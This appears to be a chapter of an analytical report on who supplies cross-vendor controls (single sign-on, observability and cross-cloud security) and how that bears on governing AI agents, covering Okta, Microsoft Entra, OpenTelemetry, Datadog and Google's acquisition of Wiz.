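Two former Salesforce executives founded Okta in 2009 to sell sign-on for any vendor's applications. Its revenue rose 12% to $2,919 million in the year to January 2026, and 5,100 customers had contracts worth more than $100,000 a year, according to marketinference's summary of its annual report (2026). In the quarter to October 2026, revenue rose 12.4% from a year earlier to $834 million, according to EconoTimes' *Okta Shares Fall 9% After Mixed Fiscal 2027 Fourth-Quarter Outlook* (2026).

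An independent supplier can therefore build a large business on a control that works across vendors, but Okta took a long time to become profitable. It still had a net loss of $355 million in fiscal 2024, about 15 years after its founding, and then earned $235 million in fiscal 2026. Okta was spending heavily to grow and might have made a profit sooner as a smaller company. Even so, a startup that sells agent controls may need investors who are willing to wait many years for a profit.

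Okta (2026) calls itself "the world's leading independent and neutral identity provider". It has no office suite or cloud platform to favour, but it can still lock in customers because their access rules are stored in its system. In 2021 it paid $6.5 billion for Auth0, another independent supplier, which sells login software to developers. A neutral supplier can also be breached. In 2023 an intruder stole files from Okta's customer support system and used them to take over the sessions of five customers.

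Microsoft also supplies sign-on across vendors. Its service, Entra ID, called Azure Active Directory until 2023, can log employees in to thousands of outside applications, including Salesforce's and Google's. In 2020 Microsoft removed the limit on the number of outside applications in the free version. It had a commercial reason to do so, because identity tools often lead to demand for its other cloud services, according to ProPublica. This is consistent with platform vendors profiting from controls that reach rival systems.

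The best public figures on Microsoft's size come from the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). It reports that 20 to 30 million people at UK organisations used Microsoft's Enterprise Mobility and Security suite in the company's 2025 financial year. The suite's UK revenue was $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which is between a third and a half of Okta's worldwide revenue, or roughly $33 to $75 per user. The suite also manages employees' devices, so Microsoft's UK revenue from identity alone must be lower.

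Competition between Microsoft and the independents didn't always make logins safer. ProPublica reported that Microsoft decided not to address a flaw later linked to the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies broke into US government agencies. Addressing it would have added "friction" for users, which the managers of Microsoft's identity product, then in a fierce rivalry with competitors, found unacceptable. Microsoft replied that it had reviewed the flaw several times, and that it weighs the disruption to customers, how easily someone could exploit a flaw and what other protections exist. If ProPublica's account is right, the rivalry weakened security, because customers notice an extra login step but can't see an undisclosed flaw.

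### Sign-on that comes with office software

Most of Microsoft's business customers use Entra ID because it comes with products such as Office 365, according to Holmes's *EU Antitrust Cops Investigate Microsoft’s Security Software Practices*. An administrator quoted in Hale's *EU antitrust team probing Microsoft ties between Entra ID and 365 services* called Entra ID and Microsoft 365 "intrinsically linked" because setting up Microsoft 365 for a company also creates an Entra directory.

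The licensing consultancy SAMexpert writes that customers who want Microsoft 365 have to use Entra ID for authentication. But Microsoft (2026) points out in a submission to the CMA that Microsoft 365 is one of the main products people sign in to with Okta. Both statements can be largely true, because Okta can check an employee's login and pass the result to Entra ID, which still holds the employee's Microsoft account. A company that buys Okta therefore usually adds it to Entra ID rather than replacing anything.

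This makes it harder for an independent to win the sale. Suppose Okta would cost the insurer $6 per employee per month, and Microsoft's identity features account for $3 of the price of its office suite. If the insurer could drop those features and save the $3, it would choose Okta whenever Okta was worth at least $3 more to it than Microsoft's version. Because the suite costs the same either way, Okta has to be worth at least $6 more. For 1,000 employees, the bundle increases the extra value Okta must offer by $36,000 a year. Since going public in 2017, Okta has warned investors in its filings that larger competitors may bundle products or sell them at no profit.

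Microsoft defends its suites by saying that many small organisations want a single supplier and that customers who prefer to combine products can do so. It told Hale that its open interfaces let customers connect services such as Ping and Okta. Its submission to the CMA cites Okta's growth as evidence of healthy competition and mentions that 48% of Okta's customers use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. A neutral supplier has most to offer those customers, while a company that uses mainly Microsoft software has less reason to pay for a second identity service.

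Okta's growth shows that bundling hasn't shut out independent vendors, but not how much larger they would be without it or how many never started because of it.

### Complaints and inquiries

Competition authorities in the US, the EU and the UK have looked at this bundling. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a broad inquiry into Microsoft in November 2024, partly about Entra ID, according to Fortune (2024). Competitors had complained that Microsoft made it harder to compete by bundling office and security software with its cloud services, Fortune (2025) reports. The FTC has since demanded information from at least six companies, including about the bundling of identity software, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI*. It was still gathering information in June 2026, according to Network World's *FTC broadens Microsoft probe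 to cloud, AI, and software bundling* (2026).

Holmes reports that the European Commission has asked at least one of Microsoft's rivals whether Microsoft prevents customers from buying competing security software. The Commission said it had received several complaints about Microsoft and was assessing them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft courts fresh regulatory scrutiny over security software practices*.

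The UK has gone furthest. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, a legal category that would let the CMA impose rules on the company. The rules could cover bundles, compatibility and customer choice (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The proposal covers five kinds of software, including security software such as Entra ID. The CMA's plans for possible further work include both security software and interoperability (EconoTimes, 2026, *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision*).

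When the CMA opened the investigation, it stressed that a designation would not assume any wrongdoing. It has to decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). In November it began asking cloud developers how they use identity and access management (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

Some respondents to the CMA argue that identity holds Microsoft's products together. Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, a research project on competition law, wrote that shared identity infrastructure links the products technically as well as commercially. An anonymous provider of enterprise software accused Microsoft of using its power in office software to capture other markets. Microsoft's competitors have an interest in such complaints, and the inquiries have not yet produced a ruling that bundling identity software harms competition. The CMA has also commissioned research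 on how easily UK customers can switch, according to its *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). That research could be more informative than either side's submissions.

### Paying extra for single sign-on

A single sign-on (SSO) service is useful only with applications that support it, and many application vendors include that support only in their more expensive plans. Critics call the extra charge the "SSO tax".

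The charge can be far more than a small company pays for the sign-on service. Suppose an insurance broker has 40 employees who all use the same 20 applications. A sign-on service at $6 per employee per month would cost $2,880 a year. If each application's vendor charges $5 more per employee per month for a plan that accepts the service, the broker pays another $48,000 a year.

Price discrimination is the most likely reason vendors charge extra for single sign-on. Once a vendor has built the feature, each additional customer costs it little. Large companies can hardly do without single sign-on, so putting it in the expensive plan is an easy way to charge them more. Vendors can answer that large customers also need more support, and that the expensive plans include other features. They charge the same whether the customer uses Okta or Entra ID, so they don't appear to be favouring one sign-on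 service over another. Even a vendor with no stake in the market for a control can keep many companies from using it by charging extra.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA studied the effect on small companies in *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024), which drew on focus groups with small companies, sign-on vendors, service providers and network auditors, according to SC Magazine's *CISA publishes recommendations for SMBs to adopt single sign-on*. CISA wrote in a 2024 fact sheet that adoption remains low, particularly among small and medium-sized businesses. CISA thinks vendors should include single sign-on in their basic service, according to aislabs' *Overcoming Barriers to Single Sign-On Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024).

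Price is only one obstacle to small companies adopting single sign-on. The blog post *CSOonline: What prevents SMBs from adopting SSO* lists others from the report, including the administrative work and a lack of technical knowledge in small IT departments. Focus groups can identify obstacles but can't measure how many companies each one deters. According to the fact sheet, the small businesses that CISA consulted also had experience adopting single sign-on, so the study may understate the problems of those that never tried. It is therefore unclear how many small companies would start using single sign-on if vendors stopped charging extra.

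This may have lasted partly because weak accountability leads to too little oversight. If the broker doesn't have single sign-on and forgets to close a former employee's account, that person could still read clients' medical details. The clients had no say in which software plan the broker bought, and the application's vendor may never suffer any of the harm.

### Identities for agents

Companies that sell identity management for employees now sell it for agents too. Okta's products register each agent with a human owner, limit which applications it can reach and let administrators withdraw its access. Ping Identity and SailPoint sell competing products, and Microsoft gives agents identities in Entra. The number of Okta's AI customers doubled in the quarter to October, according to 金融界's *Okta(OKTA.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. The report gives no starting number,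 so it's hard to tell how large this business is.

These products seem to take a lot of work to set up. Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, described strong demand for partners' help with deploying agents securely (Alspach, 2026, *Okta Sees ‘Breakout Quarter’ With Partners Amid Agentic Identity Push*). Partners took part in all 20 of Okta's largest deals that quarter. A small insurer may not be able to afford such help.

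Okta is also trying to establish a shared format. In June 2025 it announced Cross App Access, an extension of OAuth, the standard on which OpenID Connect is built. When an employee of the insurer asks an agent on platform A to look up a customer in Salesforce, the agent's platform asks the insurer's sign-on service for permission. The service checks the insurer's rules and issues a short-lived signed statement, which Salesforce accepts before giving the agent access to the records. Without this, the employee would typically approve the connection personally, and the insurer might never learn of it. But the method works only if the agent's platform, the sign-on service and Salesforce all support it.

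An agent's identity also has to include more than an employee's. Forrester lists the model an agent runs on, the tools it can use, its permissions, its spending limit and the constraints on its behaviour. Existing protocols cover parts of this. A2A, for example, has "agent cards" that describe what an agent can do, and Microsoft's registry uses similar descriptions within its proprietary system. Neither was designed to carry an agent's full identity from the tool that builds the agent to the console that supervises it.

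Standards bodies have started working on the gap. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre published a paper on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium aims for official standards on communication between agents by 2026 or 2027. SAML 2.0 came three and a half years after the Liberty Alliance began, and Microsoft took another five years to support it. On that schedule, a standard begun in February 2026 would be ready in mid-2029 and widely supported around 2034. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because several large vendors adopted MCP within about six months of its release.

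Rules for stopping access may take longer to develop than rules for granting it. When an administrator disables an employee's account in the sign-on service, the employee can't log in again, but an open session may continue until it expires. SAML 2.0 included a logout message, but many applications never supported it. The OpenID Foundation didn't approve final standards for promptly telling applications about such changes until September 2025. An employee with an open session might do little harm in an hour, but the insurer's paying agent could make thousands of payments in that time.

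Different groups supplied the formats, the service and the access that identity management needs, and the same division is emerging for agents.

| | For employees | For agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formats | Standards bodies, with platform vendors and independents as authors | Partial protocols and early proposals; no mature standard for the full identity |
| Service | Okta and other independents; Microsoft, often as part of a bundle | Largely the same companies |
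| Access | Application vendors, often only in expensive plans | Agent platforms and business software vendors, some of which charge per operation |

The price of access could matter more for agents than it did for employees. Application vendors usually charge for sign-on per employee, so the bill doesn't depend on how often employees log in. If vendors charged for each identity check on an agent, much as ServiceNow plans to charge for each operation an outside agent performs, the bill would rise with every check.

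## Who supplied observability across vendors

Companies use observability to find out what happens after a login. It means working out what software did from its telemetry, which includes logs, metrics and traces. Logs are timestamped records of single events, metrics are measurements such as payments per minute, and traces follow one request through every service that handles it.

Suppose a customer checks a claim on an insurer's website. The web server gives the request a random trace ID and starts a span, which is a record of one step with its start and end times. When the server requests the details from a claims service on another cloud, it includes the trace ID and the ID of its own span. The claims service then records a span with the same trace ID and lists the web server's span as its parent. Monitoring software later gathers all the spans with that trace ID and arranges them in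 a tree. If the page took four seconds to load and the claims service's span lasted three and a half, engineers know to investigate that step first.

Every service has to pass on the trace ID. If one drops it, the trace breaks in two, so tracing is a weakest-link system like the insurer's inventory.

Even perfect tracing wouldn't expose the double windscreen payment by itself, because the customer's two emails would start two separate traces, which staff would still have to match by policy and date.

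### Cloud providers and independents

Amazon, Microsoft and Google built CloudWatch, Azure Monitor and Cloud Monitoring mainly to monitor their own cloud services. Independent companies such as Datadog, Splunk, New Relic and Dynatrace sold tools that monitor several clouds and a customer's own servers in one place. Datadog, founded in 2010, had revenue of about $2.7 billion in 2024, close to Okta's.

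The independents had easier access to data than agent monitors have today. Much of the telemetry came from software that customers installed on machines they controlled, and cloud providers let customers' other tools read the rest through public interfaces. But each monitoring company had its own collection software and data format, so customers who changed supplier had to replace that software on every machine and often edit their applications too.

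Two open-source projects, OpenTracing and Google's OpenCensus, tried to make observability work across vendors. Their overlap split the developers who might have supported a common format, and in 2019 the projects merged into OpenTelemetry. OpenTelemetry includes code that makes applications emit telemetry, a common format for sending it, and a program called the Collector that receives the data and passes it to any monitoring product. It doesn't store or analyse the data, so customers still need a monitoring product.

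OpenTelemetry belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a non-profit that hosts shared infrastructure software. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports that the foundation gave the project its highest maturity rating in May 2026. According to the newsletter Observability News (2026), 49% of respondents to CNCF's annual survey used OpenTelemetry in production and another 26% were evaluating it. These respondents are probably more likely than most companies to use CNCF projects.

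The cloud vendors' own monitoring tools now accept OpenTelemetry data as well. Amazon began previewing direct support for OpenTelemetry metrics in CloudWatch in April 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper into Cloud Observability* (2026), and Microsoft and Google document similar ways to send data to their tools.

### Who writes OpenTelemetry

Companies support OpenTelemetry mostly by letting their employees work on it. Dozens of Splunk employees do so full-time, according to the company's *KubeCon News*. Google was the largest contributor in 2019. CNCF's *Project Journey Report* (2023) credits Splunk with 27% of all contributions up to October 2023, Microsoft with 17%, and Lightstep, a small monitoring company, with 8%. More than 1,100 other companies made the remaining contributions, about half the total.

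Those shares include comments and reviews as well as code. *The 2026 Observability Audit* (Ward, 2026) uses an analyst firm's ranking that counts only important code changes. Splunk ranks first, followed by Microsoft, Elastic, Grafana Labs and Google. Companies' own totals are harder to compare. Dynatrace claims 54,000 commits (saved code changes), almost as many as CNCF had counted for the whole project by October 2023.

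No single company controls the project. Each company can have at most two members on either of the main committees (OpenTelemetry, 2025). Ward contrasts this with OpenSearch, a tool for searching logs, where Amazon makes 73% of the important code changes and so effectively decides how the tool develops.

### Why rivals pay for a shared format

The simplest reason for monitoring companies to share data-collection code is that it saves them money. Applications use hundreds of software libraries that change all the time, and every monitoring company needs code that can collect data from them. Suppose that each year ten companies would each spend $10 million on their own code, or $20 million in total on a shared version. A company that paid 27% of the shared cost would spend $5.4 million and save $4.6 million, so free riding by some of its rivals would reduce its incentive to contribute but not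 remove it.

A shared format also helps challengers win customers from established suppliers. Katz and Shapiro's model predicts that sellers with small networks will favour compatibility most, and the contribution figures fit that fairly well. Lightstep and Grafana Labs were much smaller than Datadog, and Splunk came late to tracing. Datadog, which had its own collection software on many machines, is not among the top contributors in either ranking. But Datadog contributed some of the project's early code and says its engineers still help maintain several parts.

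Microsoft and Google have a different motive because they earn far more from computing than from monitoring. If customers can monitor an application more easily, they may run more of it in the cloud.

Customers also pushed monitoring companies to support OpenTelemetry. An engineer at GitHub told CNCF that it made the company more independent of vendors. Once enough buyers want that independence, a monitoring company that refuses to support the format loses sales.

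Suppliers could also give up their own formats because they kept other ties to their customers. The standard does not cover the dashboards, alerts and stored history that customers build up in a product. Michele Mancioppi of Dash0, a monitoring startup, said in CNCF's announcement that vendors now compete on "who does the best with the telemetry everybody has".

### The Datadog receiver

A dispute in early 2023 showed that an independent supplier can also oppose portability. An outside contributor had written a "receiver" that let OpenTelemetry's Collector accept data from Datadog's collection software, so a Datadog customer could send its data to a competitor without replacing anything on its machines. The contributor withdrew the code, reportedly at Datadog's request.

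Datadog apologised for its poor communication but did not say whether it had made the request. In *Datadog's commitment to OpenTelemetry and the open source community*, Radlein and Singh (2023) promised that the company would never try to compel anyone to withdraw a contribution. They also said that Datadog could not officially support the receiver and that the community should decide whether to accept it.

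The same post lists what Datadog had built for OpenTelemetry in the previous six months, and most of it brought OpenTelemetry data into Datadog. The company promised customers "easy and stable on-ramps" but offered no help moving data out. Datadog built this one-way connector even though it had no cloud platform to protect. A company has little reason to assign engineers to help customers leave, so the lack of support alone is weak evidence of obstruction. A request to withdraw someone else's work would be much stronger evidence.

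If Datadog did want to stop the receiver, it failed, because the project accepted the code. In June 2024, Grafana Labs' *Translate Datadog metrics into OTLP with the OpenTelemetry Collector and Grafana Alloy* announced an extension that covered metrics. By 2026 another competitor, ClickHouse, was telling Datadog's customers to keep their existing collection software while they tried ClickHouse's product.

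Competitors could do this because Datadog's collection software, like the setup files of coding agents, is on customers' own machines.

Datadog's closure of Deductive AI's accounts is weaker evidence of lock-in, because Datadog was acting against a competitor rather than a customer who wanted to leave. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointed out that Datadog's message described Deductive as "actively evaluating" the product, although Deductive's own account mentions paying for it.

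### What a shared format doesn't move

CNCF says that OpenTelemetry lets organisations switch monitoring products without rewriting the code that produces their telemetry. They still have to rebuild what they made in the old product, and reliable figures for how much work this takes are hard to find. Crest Data, which moves companies to Datadog, blames slow migrations on converting dashboards, alerts and workflows, and advertises that it can cut the time by up to 60%, according to APMdigest's *Crest Data Launches a Migration Acceleration Service for Datadog*. But Crest Data earns money because migrations are difficult, and its "up to 60%" claim sets no minimum saving.

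As a hypothetical example, if the insurer has 150 dashboards that each take four hours to rebuild and 400 alerts that each take one hour, the work would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000 at $100 an hour. AI agents could probably do much of it now, though mistakes in alerts, like mistakes in safety rules, are hard to spot.

### What Google did with Stackdriver

In May 2014 Google bought Stackdriver, a startup that monitored applications on Amazon's cloud, and built it into Google's own monitoring service. Google kept the Amazon support for a decade, although dropping it could have made its rival's cloud less convenient. In July 2021, Google Cloud still listed Amazon's services among those it monitored.

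Google then withdrew the built-in connection. Google Cloud's *AWS CloudWatch metrics in Connector projects* explains that customers could not create new connections after 21 August 2023, and that existing ones would stop collecting Amazon's metrics a year later. Google recommended a free open-source replacement, which it says covers more of Amazon's services and can cost up to eight times less. Customers have to run the program themselves on a Google virtual machine, and they had to rebuild every chart, dashboard and alert that used the old metrics. So customers may have to rebuild their monitoring even when they keep the same supplier and data source.

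Google more likely withdrew the connector because it wanted to stop maintaining something an open-source tool could replace than because of competitive strategy. A company that uses both clouds can still monitor them from Google's console, and Google, as the smaller cloud provider, had good reason to support customers who also used Amazon.

Stackdriver's customers still lost an independent supplier when Google bought the company. They eventually needed a Google Cloud project to monitor Amazon's machines, and Google decided how long to support the connection. If a platform vendor buys an agent-monitoring company, it might likewise support rivals for years and then leave customers to maintain the connectors themselves.

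### A common format for agents

OpenTelemetry is now extending its format to AI. Its "semantic conventions" are agreed names for the things telemetry describes, so a monitoring product can find, say, which model an agent used. The generative AI conventions cover calls to models, tools and other agents, as well as the shared protocol MCP and the results of quality tests.

These conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists their status as "Development". As of May, Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) found no public date for a stable version. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* reported that they were still in development in August, and the monthly summaries in Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* mention no stable version up to October. Names can change until a stable version is released.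 For example, version 1.37 replaced the field for the AI system with one for its provider, so an alert that used the old name could stop working without any error.

The conventions also omit much of what the insurer needs for oversight. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that they suit debugging better than auditing, because they identify the software that acted but not who authorised the action.

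| What the insurer wants to know | Whether the conventions record it |
|---|---|
| Which agent and version acted | Yes |
| Which tool it called | Yes |
| What the messages contained | Only if the customer turns this on |
| How many tokens (units of text) it used | Yes, but not whether a spending limit applied |
| Who authorised the agent, and within what limits | No |
| Whether a person approved the payment | No, but there is a proposal |
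| Whether a rule blocked an action | No, but there is a proposal |
| What another vendor's agent did after a hand-off | Only if that vendor continues the trace and shares its records |

The missing record of blocked actions matters because an auditor may ask for proof that a control worked. If a check had stopped the second windscreen payment, the trace might show no payment and no reason for its absence. *GenAI semantic event for pre-execution judgment and negative proof*, by the GitHub user slovingu8688-beep, proposed a standard event for actions that a system considered but did not carry out. Another proposal to OpenTelemetry would record whether a security check allowed an action, blocked it, issued a warning or asked a person.

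Competition affects even these details. One reviewer of the security proposal wanted the names of particular products' rule sets removed, so that no product would look favoured before the project had agreed on the format.

A hand-off between vendors is harder to standardise because it depends on both vendors. Since version 1.41, the conventions have distinguished an agent that a program calls remotely from one that runs inside it, so platform A could record that it called an agent on B. But the insurer would see what that agent did only if B accepted A's trace ID, attached it to its own spans and exported them. TrueFoundry similarly says of MCP that the conventions can keep a trace connected but can't guarantee that every product emits it.

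Platform vendors have some reason to cooperate. Amazon uses OpenTelemetry to show developers what their agents do on its Bedrock AgentCore service, and OpenTelemetry's conventions have sections for OpenAI, Anthropic, Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure. However, a section for a provider doesn't prove that the provider supports the conventions, since anyone can write code that records calls to OpenAI's models.

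Older formats are also still in use. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* lists OpenInference, which Arize's Phoenix product uses, and OpenLLMetry, which Traceloop uses. The differences may soon matter little, because in May OpenTelemetry's Collector added a component that converts AI telemetry to a common form. Recovering an approval that nobody recorded is harder than converting names.

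### Who bought the AI monitoring companies

Larger companies have bought many of the independent firms that monitor or test AI. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Anhaia, 2026) notes that the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026, and that Cisco, which already owned Splunk, announced in April that it intended to buy Galileo. Snowflake, which sells a data platform and tools for building agents, bought TruEra in 2024, and Frontier now lists the two as one entry. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, whose software tracks how AI models train.

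| Company | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Service to outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanloop | Anthropic | AI models and agents | Closed in September 2025 |
| Neptune | OpenAI | AI models and agents | Neptune said it would wind this down |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | AI models and agents | Promptfoo promised to keep supporting other AI providers |
| TruEra | Snowflake | Data platform | Its open-source testing tool remains available |
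| Langfuse | ClickHouse | Databases | Unclear, but its core code is open source |
| Galileo | Cisco | Networking, security and monitoring | Unclear |
| Arize | Dynatrace | Monitoring | Unclear |

Two of the three companies that AI labs acquired stopped serving outside customers or planned to stop, so those customers had to find another supplier. That is a much worse record than Google's with Stackdriver, but the labs may not have been trying to deny rivals a tool. Anthropic mainly wanted Humanloop's staff, and OpenAI wanted Neptune's software for its own research.

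ClickHouse, Cisco and Dynatrace have less reason to favour one agent platform, but their acquisitions may still reduce choice. Dynatrace and Cisco each sold monitoring products that competed with those of the companies they were buying, and having fewer independent vendors reduces the pressure to make records easy to move.

Anhaia advises companies to make their software emit OpenTelemetry data so that they can change monitoring suppliers easily. This protects the insurer's future traces if its supplier closes or loses interest in other platforms. It protects testing less well, because much of the value of testing is in the test cases and scoring rules staff have written over time. OpenTelemetry has a standard way to record a test's result, but the insurer would have to export the test itself before the supplier shut down.

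## Who supplied security across clouds

Companies that rent servers and storage from several cloud providers have to protect all of these resources from attackers. Each provider has its own system of settings and permissions, and one mistake can open a database to the internet. Cross-cloud security tools read each provider's settings and logs, look for openings attackers could use, and rank them by urgency.

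### Finding dangerous combinations

Suppose the insurer runs 2,000 servers on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Of these, 200 accept connections from the internet, 300 run software with a serious known flaw, and 100 can read claimants' medical details. A tool that reported every problem separately would raise 600 alerts. If the problems are unrelated, only one or two servers will have all three (2,000 × 10% × 15% × 5% = 1.5), and the security team should fix those first.

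To find them, the tool builds a graph of servers, accounts and data stores, joining two with a line if one gives access to the other. It then searches for routes from the internet to sensitive data.

Some attack routes cross from one cloud to another. A server on Amazon's cloud might hold a forgotten key to a database on Google's. Amazon's own tool could find a flaw in the server but might not identify what the key opens, while Google's would show only a database that accepts valid keys. Someone has to combine records from both platforms to see the danger.

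### How Wiz reads rival clouds

Independent companies sold security tools that worked across clouds before the big cloud providers did. Dome9, Evident.io and RedLock had all started by 2015, and security companies bought all three in 2018. Wiz, whose founders had worked on cloud security at Microsoft, started in 2020 and grew much larger.

Wiz became known for an "agentless" approach, as SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud unveils agentic AI security strategy with Wiz integration* (2026) describes it. "Agent" here means a monitoring program on each machine, not an AI system. On Amazon's cloud, the basic method has four steps:

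1. The customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions that Wiz's own account may borrow. Most of these permissions only allow reading.
2. Wiz calls Amazon's interfaces to list the customer's servers, settings, accounts and permissions.
3. It copies the servers' disks and scans the copies for flawed software and stray keys, so the scan doesn't slow the servers down.
4. It adds the results to its graph and ranks the dangerous routes.

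Microsoft's and Google's clouds have similar interfaces. Customers also use these interfaces to run their own systems, so a cloud provider could hardly close them to keep Wiz out. Wiz therefore needed much less cooperation from the platforms than a supplier of agent controls does.

Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, reached $100 million in 2022 and passed $1 billion in 2025, according to the news site Parameter. Okta took about 12 years to reach $1 billion in revenue.

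### Google's offer

Wiz turned down a $23 billion offer from Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2024. Techzine's *Google closes $32B Wiz deal, its largest acquisition ever* reports that the two sides disagreed about whether Wiz would remain a separate unit. MediaLaws' *EU clearance of Google/Wiz*, a legal commentary, says that Wiz cited its plan to go public. In March 2025, Google announced that it had agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion in cash (Google, 2025).

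MediaLaws argues that Google had to offer more than Wiz expected to achieve alone, which suggests that Google highly valued Wiz's position across rival clouds. A platform vendor can have reason to outbid other buyers for an independent supplier. But press reports put Wiz's recurring revenue at about $500 million at the time of the first offer and $700 million at the time of the second, so both offers were worth about 46 times revenue. The increase between the offers therefore isn't evidence of a strategic premium, though each may have included one.

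The deal closed on 11 March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), an announcement from Google's lawyers. Google (2026) said Wiz would keep its brand and its "commitment to securing customers across all cloud environments". Wiz's *It's Official* listed those clouds as Amazon's, Microsoft's, Google's and Oracle's. Google had also promised in 2025 to keep offering other companies' security products in its marketplace. US and European regulators cleared the deal without conditions, so they did not make these promises binding.

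### How regulators judged Google's incentive

The US Department of Justice opened an in-depth investigation but ended it early, in a decision dated 24 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Clears DOJ Antitrust Hurdle for $32 Billion Wiz Deal* (2025). US agencies don't give reasons for such decisions, so the European reasoning is more informative.

In *Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz* (2026), the European Commission considered what would happen if Google bundled Wiz with its existing products, or if Wiz stopped working with other clouds. The Commission found that customers could switch to several credible competitors in either case. It also noted that Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud infrastructure. This reasoning assumes that customers would leave if Google broke its promises, so it doesn't depend on Google keeping them.

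Google would probably lose money by abruptly withdrawing Wiz's support for other clouds. Suppose, for illustration, that poor support for those clouds would cost Wiz $400 million a year in revenue, $300 million of it profit. If Google Cloud earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would need $1.5 billion a year in new business to make up the loss. Customers who dropped Wiz could buy another security tool, which is much easier than moving their servers to Google.

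Google would lose less business if Wiz's support for rival clouds slipped gradually. If Wiz supported each new Google service at once and each new Amazon service six months later, few customers would leave over any single delay. According to MediaLaws, a coalition that included the Open Markets Institute and SOMO, a research group that studies corporate power, argued that switching security suppliers is expensive and that Google will be tempted to align Wiz's development with its own cloud. SOMO also argued that competition from Amazon and Microsoft would not stop Google from raising barriers to smaller cloud providers.

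MediaLaws adds that Google already owned the security companies Chronicle, Siemplify and Mandiant. A customer might find a substitute for Wiz but not for all four companies' products together. This is a reasonable objection to judging each acquisition separately, though customers can still combine products from several suppliers.

The Commission also asked whether Wiz would give Google sensitive data about rival clouds. It concluded that the data was not commercially sensitive and that other security companies could generally obtain it too.

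### Support since the deal closed

Google appears to have kept its promise so far. In April 2026, Wiz announced support for agents built on Amazon's AgentCore, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, as well as on Google's own platform. Techzine's *Google Cloud and Wiz build multi-cloud platform on top of Security Graph* (2026) took this as a sign that Google did not intend to limit Wiz to its own cloud. Nearly six months after the acquisition closed, Wiz reported 300 integrations with other companies' products, including recent ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

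Wiz was still investigating attacks on Amazon's cloud in the autumn. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, an attacker used credentials from the Amazon account of Qubole, a data-processing company. Qubole's customers had created roles that trusted that account, much as Wiz's customers do for Wiz. The attacker used those roles to collect secrets and read stored data. The investigation is evidence that Wiz continued to support Amazon's cloud, but the attack also shows the risk of giving any outside supplier access to a company's clouds.

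AWS's *Third-party product integrations with Security Hub CSPM* still lists Wiz among the products that send findings to Amazon's security console. But when AWS began reselling 14 partners' security products through that console, it included Wiz's competitor Upwind and not Wiz. Amazon may have preferred not to sell a product that Google was buying, or Amazon and Wiz may never have discussed a resale deal.

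A list of integrations doesn't show how well each one works. Customers could learn more by comparing how soon Wiz starts checking new services on each cloud and how many checks it has for each cloud. They could also look at whose flaws Wiz's researchers publish. Since the purchase, the researchers have reported one in an Amazon coding tool and one in Microsoft's GitHub. If they published few flaws in Google's products over several years, customers would have reason to doubt Wiz's independence.

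### The cloud providers' own tools

Microsoft extended its security tool to rival clouds early, releasing support for Amazon's and Google's in January 2021, according to its *Protecting multi-cloud environments with Azure Security Center* (2021). It renamed the tool Microsoft Defender for Cloud later that year. Basic checks are free, including on rival clouds, but searching for routes an attacker could take requires a paid plan.

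| Cloud provider's tool | When it began to cover rival clouds | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | January 2021 | Searching for attack routes costs extra |
| Google Security Command Center | 2024 | Only the Enterprise edition covers other clouds |
| AWS Security Hub | July 2026 | Launched with Microsoft's cloud |

The limit on Google's tool comes from Google Cloud's *Google Security Command Center (SCC) H2 2025 Product Release Summary* (2026).

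Amazon has the largest cloud business and was the last to cover a rival, which fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that sellers with large networks tend to resist compatibility. But under their model, Google, the smallest of the three, would have moved first. Microsoft may have moved before Google because it already had a large security business and so had more to gain from selling to Amazon's and Google's customers.

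According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS Security Hub expands coverage to Microsoft Azure* (2026), Amazon's Security Hub began checking virtual machines, containers, functions and identities on Microsoft's Azure cloud on 14 July 2026. It shows the results in the same format as findings from Amazon's cloud. Amazon gives customer demand as its reason for the expansion. Michael Fuller, its director of security services, said customers had told Amazon not to make them buy another tool when they already had Security Hub.

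According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS turns Security Hub into an AI and multicloud security control plane* (2026), Security Hub checks an Azure resource soon after its settings change, whereas many competitors check once every 24 hours. Fuller said that customers need only give Amazon read-only access once, and the access AWS describes for finding and checking resources is read-only. But AWS says the person who sets up the connection needs much wider powers, including the right to create policies that automate "diagnostic settings and remediation". The connection can therefore change some Azure settings as well as read them.

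The AI inventory Amazon announced the same day covers models and agents on its own cloud, including those built with AgentCore, but it doesn't yet cover rivals' agents. The insurer could use Security Hub to check its Azure servers, but it would need another product, such as Wiz or Agent 365, to list an agent built with Copilot Studio.

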